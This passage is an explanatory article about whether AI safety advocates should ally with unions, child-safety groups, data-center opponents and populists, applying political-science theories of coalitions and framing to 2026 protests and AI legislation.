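# AI risk concerns in coalitions with other political grievances

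## How a worry about technology joins a larger political fight

Campaigns to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often bring together people who want different things from regulation. On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump and a leading right-wing populist, spoke one after the other at an event in Washington against unchecked AI. Both attacked the power of the technology industry, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Such a broad alliance can reach voters and legislators whom specialists in AI risk would not reach alone. It can also draw those specialists into other groups' political disputes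 and produce a law that does little about the danger that first concerned them.

The specialists work on *AI safety*, which is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Many of them worry most about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They mostly expect it to come from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. *AI ethics* is a neighboring field of research and advocacy that focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. A *coalition* consists of groups that act together for a measure while keeping different goals, so Sanders and Bannon could belong to one even if they never agreed about China.

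### The groups and what they want

Observers disagree on how many camps there are in the AI debate. Schneier counts three in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, while McQue (2026) finds a wider range of competing voices in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR. For studying alliances, it helps to sort people by their complaints and the remedies they favor.

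| Group | Main complaint | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Developers are building systems that they may be unable to control | Testing and disclosure duties for the largest developers; for some, a pause or a ban on superintelligence |
| AI ethics researchers | Systems already in use discriminate, surveil and exploit | Audits, limits on data collection, bans on particular uses |
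| Unions | Employers use AI to replace, monitor and discipline workers | Bargaining rights over AI at work, human review of dismissals |
| Civil-rights groups | Police, landlords and employers use biased systems against minorities | Anti-discrimination law, limits on police use |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots and social media harm minors | Age limits, safer design, the right to sue companies |
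| Data center opponents | Large computing sites raise power bills and use up land and water | Local moratoria, rules that make operators pay for their own power |
| The populist right | Technology "oligarchs" rule over citizens, and China profits from American technology | Tougher rules for the companies, no chips for China |

People can fit more than one category. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, came to the September event as a labor leader and, in an interview that Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026), asked politicians to make safety as important as innovation.

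People disagree about whether the complaints lower in the table are related to AI risk at all. Those who think AI is dangerous because a few companies are accountable to nobody see job losses, power bills and loss of control as results of the same cause. Others think the danger is fundamentally technical, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its makers intend, and they see power bills as a separate subject. People in the second group sometimes accuse the first of building an *omnicause*, a critical term for a movement that takes on all of its members' grievances.

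### Widening the conflict

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of why one side in a dispute would want outside allies in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes whatever Harry does, because changing the number of participants always changes the balance of forces. The side losing a small fight therefore has good reason to bring in bystanders, while the winning side has good reason to keep them out. Schattschneider called these moves the socialization and the privatization of conflict. Appeals to justice or equal treatment tend to draw the public in, while appeals to private enterprise or local control tend to keep it out.

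An argument between researchers and an AI company over how to test a new model is a small fight. Few outsiders follow it, and the company has the model, the money and the final decision. The researchers can improve their odds by drawing in outsiders, but those outsiders bring concerns of their own. Schattschneider recognized this problem. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes on his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, quotes a warning that expansion may prove "extremely distasteful to the original participants". The example given is the Democratic Party, whose old local organizations were at odds with the many newcomers who joined after 1932.

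In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of that book, Schattschneider (1960) draws the political world as a circle cut by a line, AB, with everyone on one side or the other. A second line, CD, cuts the circle at another angle, so that some former enemies become allies and some former allies become enemies. People cannot fight hard along both lines at once. To open the new conflict they must play down the old one, and so conflicts compete: "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less." In the 1890s, on this account, revived hostility between North and South divided the western and southern branches of the Populist movement, a farmers' revolt that had united them on economic grounds, without anyone having to refute the Populists' economics.

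A small group with an unusual worry gains numbers when it joins a larger political fight, but its own concern may end up well down the list of priorities. Schattschneider describes the camps in such a fight as "coalitions of inferior interests held together by a dominant interest". The danger is greatest when the fight divides the parties. In *polarization*, opinion on an issue comes to follow party loyalty, so a voter who feared advanced AI last year may drop the fear if it becomes the other party's slogan.

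The level of government also affects the scope of a conflict. Wikisum's notes quote Schattschneider's calculation that moving a quarrel from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3,500,000 increases its scope 3,500 times. But moving a fight to a higher level does not always widen it. Schattschneider observed that one sure way to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it. *Preemption*, a national law or order that blocks states from making their own rules, can do this if Congress blocks state rules and then passes none of its own.

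Schattschneider offered all this as a way of looking at politics and said that a point of view cannot be proved. Observers can use it to study who joined a fight, what the fight was about before and after, and who lost their place in it, but it doesn't show how often small groups win or lose by widening a conflict.

### Bridging and extending a frame

Sociologists explain how a person with one complaint comes to support a campaign about another by studying *frames*, the interpretations by which people decide what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), Snow, Rochford and colleagues argued that people take part in a movement only when their own frame and the organization's have come into line in some way, and that this takes continuing work by both sides. They drew on field research among two religious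 movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. They described four ways of doing this work, two of which are relevant to coalitions.

*Frame bridging* means linking two separate complaints so that supporters of one come to support the other. *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, adds that the two frames should be ideologically compatible but not yet connected through any organization. Parents who blame a chatbot for harming their child and researchers who fear loss of control may never have met. If both already believe that companies release products before understanding them, a joint letter can link their complaints without either side having to change its mind.

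In *frame extension*, an organization expands its program to include issues that matter to the people it hopes to recruit. An AI safety group does this if it starts campaigning on electricity prices because prospective members care about them. The campaign gives the group something new to say to those people, but it also changes how the group describes its purpose.

Campaigners have good reasons to link AI risk to other grievances. Benford and Snow's review cites work by Gerhards and Rucht on West German campaigns against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, whose activists linked their case to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. Gerhards and Rucht hypothesized that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups, provided that people find the connection between the problems plausible. The review also stresses that a frame moves people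 more easily when it matches their everyday experience. This puts AI safety at a disadvantage to concerns such as electricity bills, because nobody has experienced a superintelligence.

Frame extension can blur a movement's goals. Benford and Snow report studies in which it set off internal quarrels over ideological "purity", efficiency and turf. They also describe Babb's study of the American labor movement between 1866 and 1886, in which members extended the frame themselves, their leaders found the result unpalatable, and the movement became unstable. Leaders who start extending a frame therefore do not necessarily control which issues are added. Benford and Snow also note that researchers had made little systematic study of bridging and that only a few had examined failed framing attempts, so it is hard to say how often the method works.

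### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups can also become allies without framing the issue in the same way. When the economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he found that companies sometimes feared losing the costly rules he hoped to remove. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because closed bars sent customers to illegal sellers. Regulators were content as well, since a simple closing rule is easy to administer.

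The story requires a public concern big enough to justify a rule, and a rule that moves money or protection toward particular people. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. Yandle expected such rules to last because the people who gain from them will defend them.

In AI, the obvious candidate for bootlegger is a large developer that can afford to comply with a licensing rule that would put a smaller rival out of business. But Yandle listed labor as well as industry among those who want protection from competition and technological change, so a union that seeks to slow automation could be a bootlegger too, though it would no doubt present itself as a Baptist. The labels describe supporters' motives, which don't determine whether a rule is good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

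Moral support is valuable enough that interested parties sometimes manufacture it through *astroturfing*, which means presenting organized or paid advocacy as spontaneous public support.

### How an alliance comes apart

Three further terms describe problems that can arise even among sincere allies. *Remedy mismatch* occurs when allies agree that something is wrong, but the fix one wants does little for the other. A rule that makes data centers pay for their own power could lower household bills without requiring anyone to test the AI that runs there. Whether such a rule would also slow developers is an empirical question. Sanders and Bannon were further apart on China, since a treaty requires contact that a quarantine would end.

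A *side deal* is a settlement that satisfies one ally and removes its reason to fight for the rest. On the day of the September event, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from energy costs tied to data centers, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, held that companies, not Congress, should police AI safety. The bill would be a side deal if it satisfied the people who oppose data centers.

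A separate settlement does not always have this effect. Weingarten kept demanding action from elected officials even though Weingarten's union had already signed an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data from use in AI training. Another ally, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law.

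*Movement capture* occurs when a movement's larger or louder members replace its goals with their own. A side deal leaves AI safety advocates short of allies. After capture, they may still have plenty of allies, but the campaign's demands no longer include what they joined it to get.

### An invented vote

In a hypothetical case, a bill needs 50 votes to pass. It has three parts: independent testing of the most powerful AI models, notice to workers before an automated dismissal, and age checks for chatbots. AI safety advocates bring 10 votes, labor brings 25 and child-safety groups bring 20, so the bill passes with 55.

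Now suppose that the legislature's leaders, who dislike the testing rule, offer labor its notice requirement in a separate bill, and labor accepts. Without labor's 25 votes, the original bill has 30, which is 20 short of passing, so it still needs at least 20 of labor's votes. Labor's legislators have no reason to keep supporting it if they were only trading votes, but most of them might if frame bridging has persuaded them that testing AI models is worthwhile in itself.

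The numbers show another weakness. Each group has a veto on paper, because 55 votes minus any one group's share is less than 50, but some groups are easier to replace than others. The coalition would need 20 new votes without labor, 15 without the child-safety groups, and five without the safety advocates. Any opponent who controls five votes can offer them on condition that the testing rule is dropped, and labor and the child-safety groups can then pass their own two parts with exactly 50.

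Real cases can end in any of three ways, and a headline about an "AI bill" passing may fit them all:

- **The ally's help passes the safety measure.** All 55 votes hold and the testing rule becomes law. To credit the alliance, one must also show that the measure would have failed without the ally, as it plainly would here with only 10 votes.
- **Legislators drop the safety measure.** The side deal can sink the whole bill, or the five replacement votes can carry it through without the testing rule. In the latter case the allies win and the safety advocates do not.
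- **Legislators rewrite the safety measure.** The section on testing stays in the bill, but companies now test their own models, or test only for harm to minors. The vote count shows nothing unusual, and one has to compare the first text with the last.

A rewritten rule is the hardest outcome to judge. With only ten votes, the advocates could not have passed anything alone, so even a weak testing rule may be a gain. But it may equally leave legislators tired of the subject and make a stronger rule harder to pass the following year.

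## The case for joining broad coalitions

Advocates who want the AI safety movement to join larger political fights point first to its small size. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people joined Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco march asking AI companies to commit to a pause if their rivals did the same. It was the largest AI safety protest in the United States up to then, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, and earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who helped organize the march, put the turnout nearer 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Krueger thought that, despite the flyers, virtually everyone had come because they knew somebody who was going. A movement that recruits through friends of friends grows slowly, whereas a union or a parents' group already has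 members to call on.

Three organizers make the case for allies in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer ("normies" are people outside the field). Alex McCoy is head of left coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and now runs the AI Risk Network and GuardRail Now, which explain extinction risk to general audiences. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains online video creators to talk about AI safety.

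### From small numbers to shared power

The industry can outspend its critics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and put its total at $140 million. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety's arguments will never outweigh the industry's "hard power in dollars and political influence" unless the movement allies with groups that have power of their own.

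Organized voters can help stop a data center without first being persuaded about superintelligence. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people, more than a hundred speakers opposed a proposed data center at a planning meeting that ran past two in the morning, Understanding AI reported. The township paused data center development for six months, and the project's backers later withdrew their proposal.

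McCoy also expects Congress to legislate on AI, and the organized groups that take part to shape the result. A safety group that stays away to protect its message will still have to live with a law it didn't help write.

McCoy wants recruitment to follow a rule from left-wing organizing, which puts the people most affected at the center because they "are going to fight the hardest". Transformer's examples include graduates who cannot find work, women whom strangers have humiliated with fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few such people work in AI safety. Singh, who grew up in India, doubts that a field where brown people have no voice will find solutions that benefit them.

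Sherman is the most tactical of the three. Extinction is his main worry, but he thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI policy at his office, a developer is building a data center behind the school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the older child talks of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman would recruit each of them through the worry they already have. He would also have ordinary people speak in their own communities, which carries risks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the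 language.

Sherman, McCoy and Singh want somewhat different things from an alliance. Sherman's plan fails if people who join over other grievances never come to care about AI risk. McCoy thinks those people are already fighting the right enemy. Singh's argument doesn't depend on a coalition winning extra votes, because it concerns whose interests a safe AI would serve.

Their argument is much stronger on why AI safety needs many supporters than on how those supporters would help it. Howell's residents stopped a data center because that was their goal. A legislator who gives organized voters what they ask for will help AI safety only if those voters also ask for AI safety measures.

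### The inside strategy

Most AI safety advocates used to avoid the public. They worked on safety teams at AI companies, advised officials or worked at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". They kept quiet because they worried, with reason, that alarm about superintelligence might persuade ambitious people to build it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, meant as a warning, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

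Insider advocacy also produced results. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set up a transparency regime for AI, Britain's AI Security Institute hired researchers from leading labs to evaluate models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was soon preparing to weaken and delay its act. Supporters of coalitions conclude that a policy without voters behind it lasts only while politicians who favor it hold office. That is a reasonable explanation for the fate of the executive order, which any later president could revoke, but it fits Britain's institute less well, since the institute has survived without a mass movement behind it.

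Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley did more than almost anyone to shape the debate on existential risk. For decades they treated persuading the general public as a distraction, but they have since written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares toured with the book and spoke at Stop the AI Race, and in February 2026 the two met Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices. Transformer attributes the change to their reluctantly discovering that insiders could not do this alone. Their example supports public campaigning, but they campaigned on the extinction warning itself, so it offers little support for campaigning on jobs or electricity.

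Stop the AI Race was not meant to be a broad coalition either. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that the organizers "didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible". They chose a demand that AI company staff might support and mainly wanted to reach employees who had joined Anthropic expecting it to develop AI responsibly. The turnout of 200 is therefore a poor measure of how many people a warning about extinction can draw.

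### Is there one disease?

McCoy describes job loss, surveillance, harm to children and data centers as "symptoms" of a single problem, "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who are concentrating power in their companies. He says people who fear extinction have been fighting the same problem from another angle. If he is right, a safety group that campaigns on jobs is still working on that problem.

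One check is whether people would be any more likely to keep control of advanced AI if an ally got what it wanted.

Job loss has the best claim to a causal link with AI risk. Governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and buy things, and this need gives ordinary people some leverage even where the law gives them none. If AI does most of the work, that leverage shrinks. This could lead to *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose their say over institutions bit by bit without any AI ever seizing power. Job displacement is one step in that process, so a union that keeps people in work that institutions need is dealing with part of the same problem as a safety researcher. Winning generous severance pay doesn't address that problem, because the union's members get money but are no longer needed. Job protections would also do little against a sudden loss of control over AI,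 which could happen while nearly everyone still has a job.

A company that answers to nobody can skip a test because a rival might release first, and pressure from any outside group could prevent this. But even a publicly owned laboratory with scrupulous managers could lose control of a system it did not know how to align with its intentions. Breaking up the largest companies, an obvious remedy for concentrated power, might even increase the number of companies competing to release first.

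Several speakers at Stop the AI Race talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. This concern overlaps with AI risk partly for a technical reason, since in both cases a company has released a system whose behavior it cannot reliably control. A right to sue would give companies a reason to be more careful in general, while an age limit would protect teenagers without changing the system.

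Surveillance matters mostly in the later stages of an AI risk scenario. It strengthens whoever already holds power and makes it harder for everyone else to organize against them, so it could make a gradual loss of influence permanent. But restricting police cameras would not make an advanced AI system easier to control.

Some complaints share only an opponent with AI safety. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about the case at an AI protest in London in February 2026. She argued that even technology monopolies must answer to the law. Her win might well encourage campaigners against AI companies, but lower app prices don't affect whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

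McCoy's diagnosis fits the slow ways people could lose control of AI much better than the fast one. People who fear gradual disempowerment have good reason to see a union as a natural ally. That reason is weaker for people who expect a single system to escape its makers, and they can turn down the alliance without looking down on ordinary people's problems.

### The London march

Kent's audience on February 28 had come to a joint march by PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Pull the Plug was a few months old and focused mainly on harms that AI already causes. Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started it with Harry Atkinson. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards.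 A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. Lurken told Transformer that both sides of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics had good points, and that people did not have to treat present and future harms as competing concerns.

Before the event, Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, warned in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that nearly everyone in AI safety likes broad coalitions in theory but has misgivings after meeting partners who don't emphasize existential risk. Miller found Pull the Plug's organizers sincere but still kept a separate sign-up page and separate demands. At the event, PauseAI (2026) called on the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step toward binding international rules.

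The programmer Phil Hazelden, who believes that AI poses an existential risk, joined the march. Understanding AI quotes him calling most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", to which he did not want to lend weight. He thought groups with deep disagreements should work together where their interests meet, but it "didn't particularly feel like the other group was cooperating with me on that". Hazelden was only one marcher, with strong tastes, but the reporter from Transformer also noticed that Kent's speech hardly touched on AI, and heard marchers repeatedly bring up data centers and water.

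*One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own review, probably gives the organizers' answer. It calls the march "a great success of coalition building" and argues that job automation and killer robots are serious in their own right and also a "good stepping stone" toward facing the risk of extinction, because people find them easier to picture. It acknowledges that campaigners are often tempted to weaken their demands, but treats the group's name as a safeguard, since a group called PauseAI would find it hard to stop asking for a pause. PauseAI's American branch takes a similar approach, welcoming people with any worry about AI provided they accept its solution, its organizing director Felix de Simone told Transformer.

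Organizers could also tell Hazelden that staying home would make the speeches worse. *You should come to the AI protest*, written for safety-minded readers before another coalition march in July 2026, argues that other marchers will take these risks more seriously if they see people speak passionately about them.

All this protects what PauseAI asks for, but gives it no control over what a partner's speakers talk about. Hazelden's complaint was about the partner.

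### Whether allies return the favor

Later in 2026 the London groups marched separately, two weeks apart, along much the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. PauseAI's March Against AI Extinction on November 21 drew around 1,000 people according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), but only hundreds according to *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion drew hundreds on December 5. The marchers included 35 people who came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data center, according to Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026).

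Pull the Plug's call to that second march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, environmental damage and harm to marginalized groups, but does not mention extinction. A few marchers evidently had wider worries, since Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us". The separate dates don't prove a quarrel, but Pull the Plug left out its former partner's main concern when it wrote its own invitation.

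American groups treated each other better that autumn. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on October 20, names National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement as partners, alongside Stop the AI Race. It also prominently quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that the Bay Area protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters and that the nationwide demands included a freeze and better regulation from Congress.

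A shared demand may help a coalition hold together groups with different concerns. A freeze on AI development would give something to both a nurse who fears automation and a researcher who fears extinction, so neither would have to wait for the other's concern to be addressed first. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement could include so many kinds of groups because they agreed on one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether groups worried about AI could agree on one. A pause has some of the same broad appeal. The writer Robin Sloan joined a march for a conditional pause in July 2026 and saw it as a chance to show that people can make choices about technology, "even if the danger isn't as existential" as some of the other marchers imagined. Sloan describes a crowd in the low hundreds in *Stop AI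 march*.

Allies can also find the extinction message a burden. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, and that warnings about superintelligence add to the exaggeration.

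### What would count against joining

In the spring of 2026, McCoy said that talk of extinction among rich technologists was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people" to a protest. By the end of the year, that message had drawn hundreds. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent. The November march had extinction in its title and drew more people than the joint march in February.

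This weakens the claim that AI safety can win public support only through other people's grievances, but it does less to weaken the claim that AI safety needs allies. The September recruits joined after alarming news that campaigners could not have planned, and a thousand marchers are still very few compared with the membership of a large union.

Sherman's case would be weaker if a survey found that people who joined over jobs or children were no more worried about losing control of AI a year later. McCoy's would be weaker if safety groups belonged to the coalition but their allies still gave up the safety provisions in bill after bill, as critics such as the commentator Anton Leicht expect. If supporters like Hazelden left faster than newcomers arrived, the alliance would shrink. Singh complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it works.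 Nobody can offer such proof for broad coalitions, because the field has so little experience of building a broad movement.

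## The case for keeping AI safety a separate cause

People who want to keep AI safety separate from other causes have different objections, and an advocate can accept one without accepting the others. In 2022, Matthew Barnett objected to backing rules that other groups had designed for their own purposes. In 2025, Anton Leicht objected to building a popular movement at all, even one led by AI safety advocates. In July 2026, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked only that the field's public figures keep quiet about subjects such as housing and immigration.

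### Rules that help by coincidence

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a portfolio website, and a few people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. Some people in AI safety saw an opportunity for an alliance. The artists were worried about their income, but the restrictions they wanted might also slow AI progress and give researchers more time to make AI safe. Barnett argued against such an alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022).

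Barnett objects that AI progress depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms. A rule that blocks one of them leaves developers free to push on with the rest. Which input is blocked also affects what kind of AI they build, and some kinds may be much easier to align with human intentions. Allies who don't worry about extinction have no reason to consider this when choosing what to restrict, so their rules would reduce the risk only by coincidence.

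If the artists won and Congress let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain, talking to the resulting AI might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Alignment researchers could also lose access to data they needed, while the companies kept buying bigger computers. If someone later thought of a better rule, Congress might find it very hard to switch.

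Commenters first criticized the example. One pointed out that the artists mostly wanted companies to ask permission or pay before training on their work, and that nobody seemed to be proposing to cut off the bulk of ordinary web text. Another thought that the clearest effect of any strong restriction would be to slow AI down, whereas the harm to alignment research was speculative. A third asked Barnett for a believable story in which a data law hurt alignment research more than it hurt risky research.

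One commenter worked out how a restriction could backfire. In this example, which uses invented numbers, building dangerous AI with today's crude methods takes 100 units of computing power and data. Safe AI built on sound theory would take 50, and unsafe AI with equally good algorithms would take only 20. A cap of 70 is ideal because it rules out the crude methods but allows safe AI. A cap of 30 is worst because it allows only unsafe AI. A cap of 10 stops everything and gives people more time, but legislators who later relax it step by step will pass through the dangerous range between 20 and 50. The commenter was far from sure that the thresholds come in this order. If they do, Barnett is right that slower is not always safer, and a copyright lobbyist would choose a cap in the right range only by luck.

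Other critics thought Barnett was comparing the artists' rules with an option nobody had. One wrote that safety advocates "almost definitely can't choose what type of regulations are adopted". With luck, the critic argued, they would get to negotiate with groups that had other interests, find out what they had in common and compromise on the rest. Barnett partly conceded the point, saying he was not asking anyone to refuse to work with the artists, only to be careful about backing a hasty measure because it seemed better than nothing. He gave paying for the artists' lobbyist as an example of what he would not endorse.

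Barnett also made an exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he wrote, helping friendly groups to pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". This exception has become more important because many people in the field now expect such AI within five years. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, in spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the forecast *AI 2027*, gave mid-2028 as his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Someone who shares that forecast can help the artists while accepting all of Barnett's reasoning.

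### How a movement might drift

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries less about other groups' bills than about what would happen to AI safety's own supporters. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that the arguments about loss of control are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform, so organizers will have to recruit people through their fears about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies. He expects these recruits to commit to a vague idea and some specific demands, and to judge the movement by whether it wins those demands.

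The useful demands keep changing. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and rules that apply once a company uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. He thought a movement built around either would have been stuck with an unworkable policy by 2025. The right rule depends on factors such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power developers use to run models rather than train them. A small group of experts can change its demands quickly, but in a mass movement such a change can look like betrayal.

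Members also have no way to see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could check whether fewer people were dying. Leicht argues that some apparent victories may even be setbacks, as when companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally.

When a movement has no lasting demand or visible measure of success, its members drift toward causes that are easier to explain and win, such as curbing corporate power or protecting the environment. Movement capture can happen this way without anyone planning it. Politicians make it more likely, because people who want "AI regulation" may reward them for a law that does little about severe risks.

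Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The campaign united people with very different complaints by asking for one thing, and he doubts that anyone could have moved them on to another issue. He cites as evidence the weak results of the anti-EU party UKIP in the years after the referendum. He thinks AI safety has no demand of that size. Transparency rules and whistleblower protection are worth having but won't bring large crowds out to protest.

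The British example is less clear-cut. Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later gathered many of the same voters behind a new party, Reform UK, focused mainly on migration. A movement can evidently survive a change of demand, but these supporters already cared about migration, so the example offers little evidence that a movement would take up a new proposal from experts.

A pause may not be as simple a demand as leaving the EU, though PauseAI would say it is just as large and simple. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht said he expects that if unemployment reached 10 percent, voters would want companies to stop deploying AI, because the systems were suddenly everywhere, but would not necessarily care whether companies stopped developing it. Companies could then withdraw AI from workplaces and use the spare computing power to build better models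 in their own laboratories. That would give office workers their pause but might leave people who fear loss of control worse off than before.

This is a clear case of remedy mismatch, but Leicht may overstate it. He himself thought that a halt to protect jobs would most likely crash investment. Because AI companies depend on customers and investors to pay for development, a crash would slow the laboratories too.

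Leicht also worries about experts' reputations. He accepts research suggesting that militant groups can help moderate ones, provided the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do this in AI safety, where few outsiders know the field and the same funders may well support both kinds of group. Once opponents learned who had paid for the movement, they could also dismiss genuine public concern as astroturfing. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer a more hopeful example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and annoyed the public, but her group says it also made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate organizations then won policy changes.

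### Narrow alliances

Leicht recommends various small organizations, each speaking for one constituency on one issue, instead of a movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse images. Other groups could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. A group this narrow is hard to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, the public is less likely to blame AI safety organizations. Leicht expects these groups to supply "cloud cover and political muscle" from one fight to the next.

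Leicht concedes that alliances can work by adding political power, which is what Alex McCoy of Humans First wants from unions and parents. He credits broad public opposition, much of it rallied by Bannon, with defeating a federal attempt to preempt state AI laws in 2025. *Seductive Salience* (2026) explains that this mixed coalition did well because its members, who ranged from "artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room", Bannon's show, only had to agree that they disliked the proposal. They began to disagree over what Congress should do instead.

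Leicht's *The Devil You Know* (2025) proposes another alliance, with the "tech right", the technology figures who had gained influence in the Trump administration. He wanted AI safety advocates to strike a deal with them covering both federal preemption and the safety of the most advanced models. He warned that the alternative was to empower populists because of their "current, incidental commitments" to AI safety. The tech right's commitments could also be called incidental. Leicht argues that its members at least understand the technology, but by his own account they have few voters behind them and lose influence as AI becomes a bigger election issue, which makes them doubtful partners for a long-term deal.

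So Leicht accepts allies as long as they trade favors and don't campaign as a single movement. That reduces the danger of capture, but it leaves AI safety more exposed to side deals like the one in the hypothetical vote. A narrow organization is built to win on its own issue and then stop. Encode's progress on abuse images shows that such a group can win something, but not that its supporters would then mobilize for a law on testing.

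Leicht would also keep some subjects out of voters' attention for as long as possible. He argues that once AI is a leading election issue, people will blame it for every rise in unemployment, and a bill's fate will depend more on the economy than on its contents. He includes the safety of advanced models among these subjects because he thinks a crude rule could be worse than none. Other policies need public attention, since Congress will never approve large-scale redistribution quietly, and for these he advises preparing sensible proposals in advance.

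Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, and that the thought "keeps me up, too". But he argues that elected representatives deserve a chance to work out a solution before the next presidential election, when voters can judge the result. This is reasonable if they pass legislation in that time. He also grants that advocates would be rational to go to the public if companies spend heavily to block every compromise.

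### The astronomer's other opinions

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an Asteroid Deflection Institute. Between appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people start to wonder how real the asteroid threat can be if she has time for other causes, and they come to see it as a political issue.

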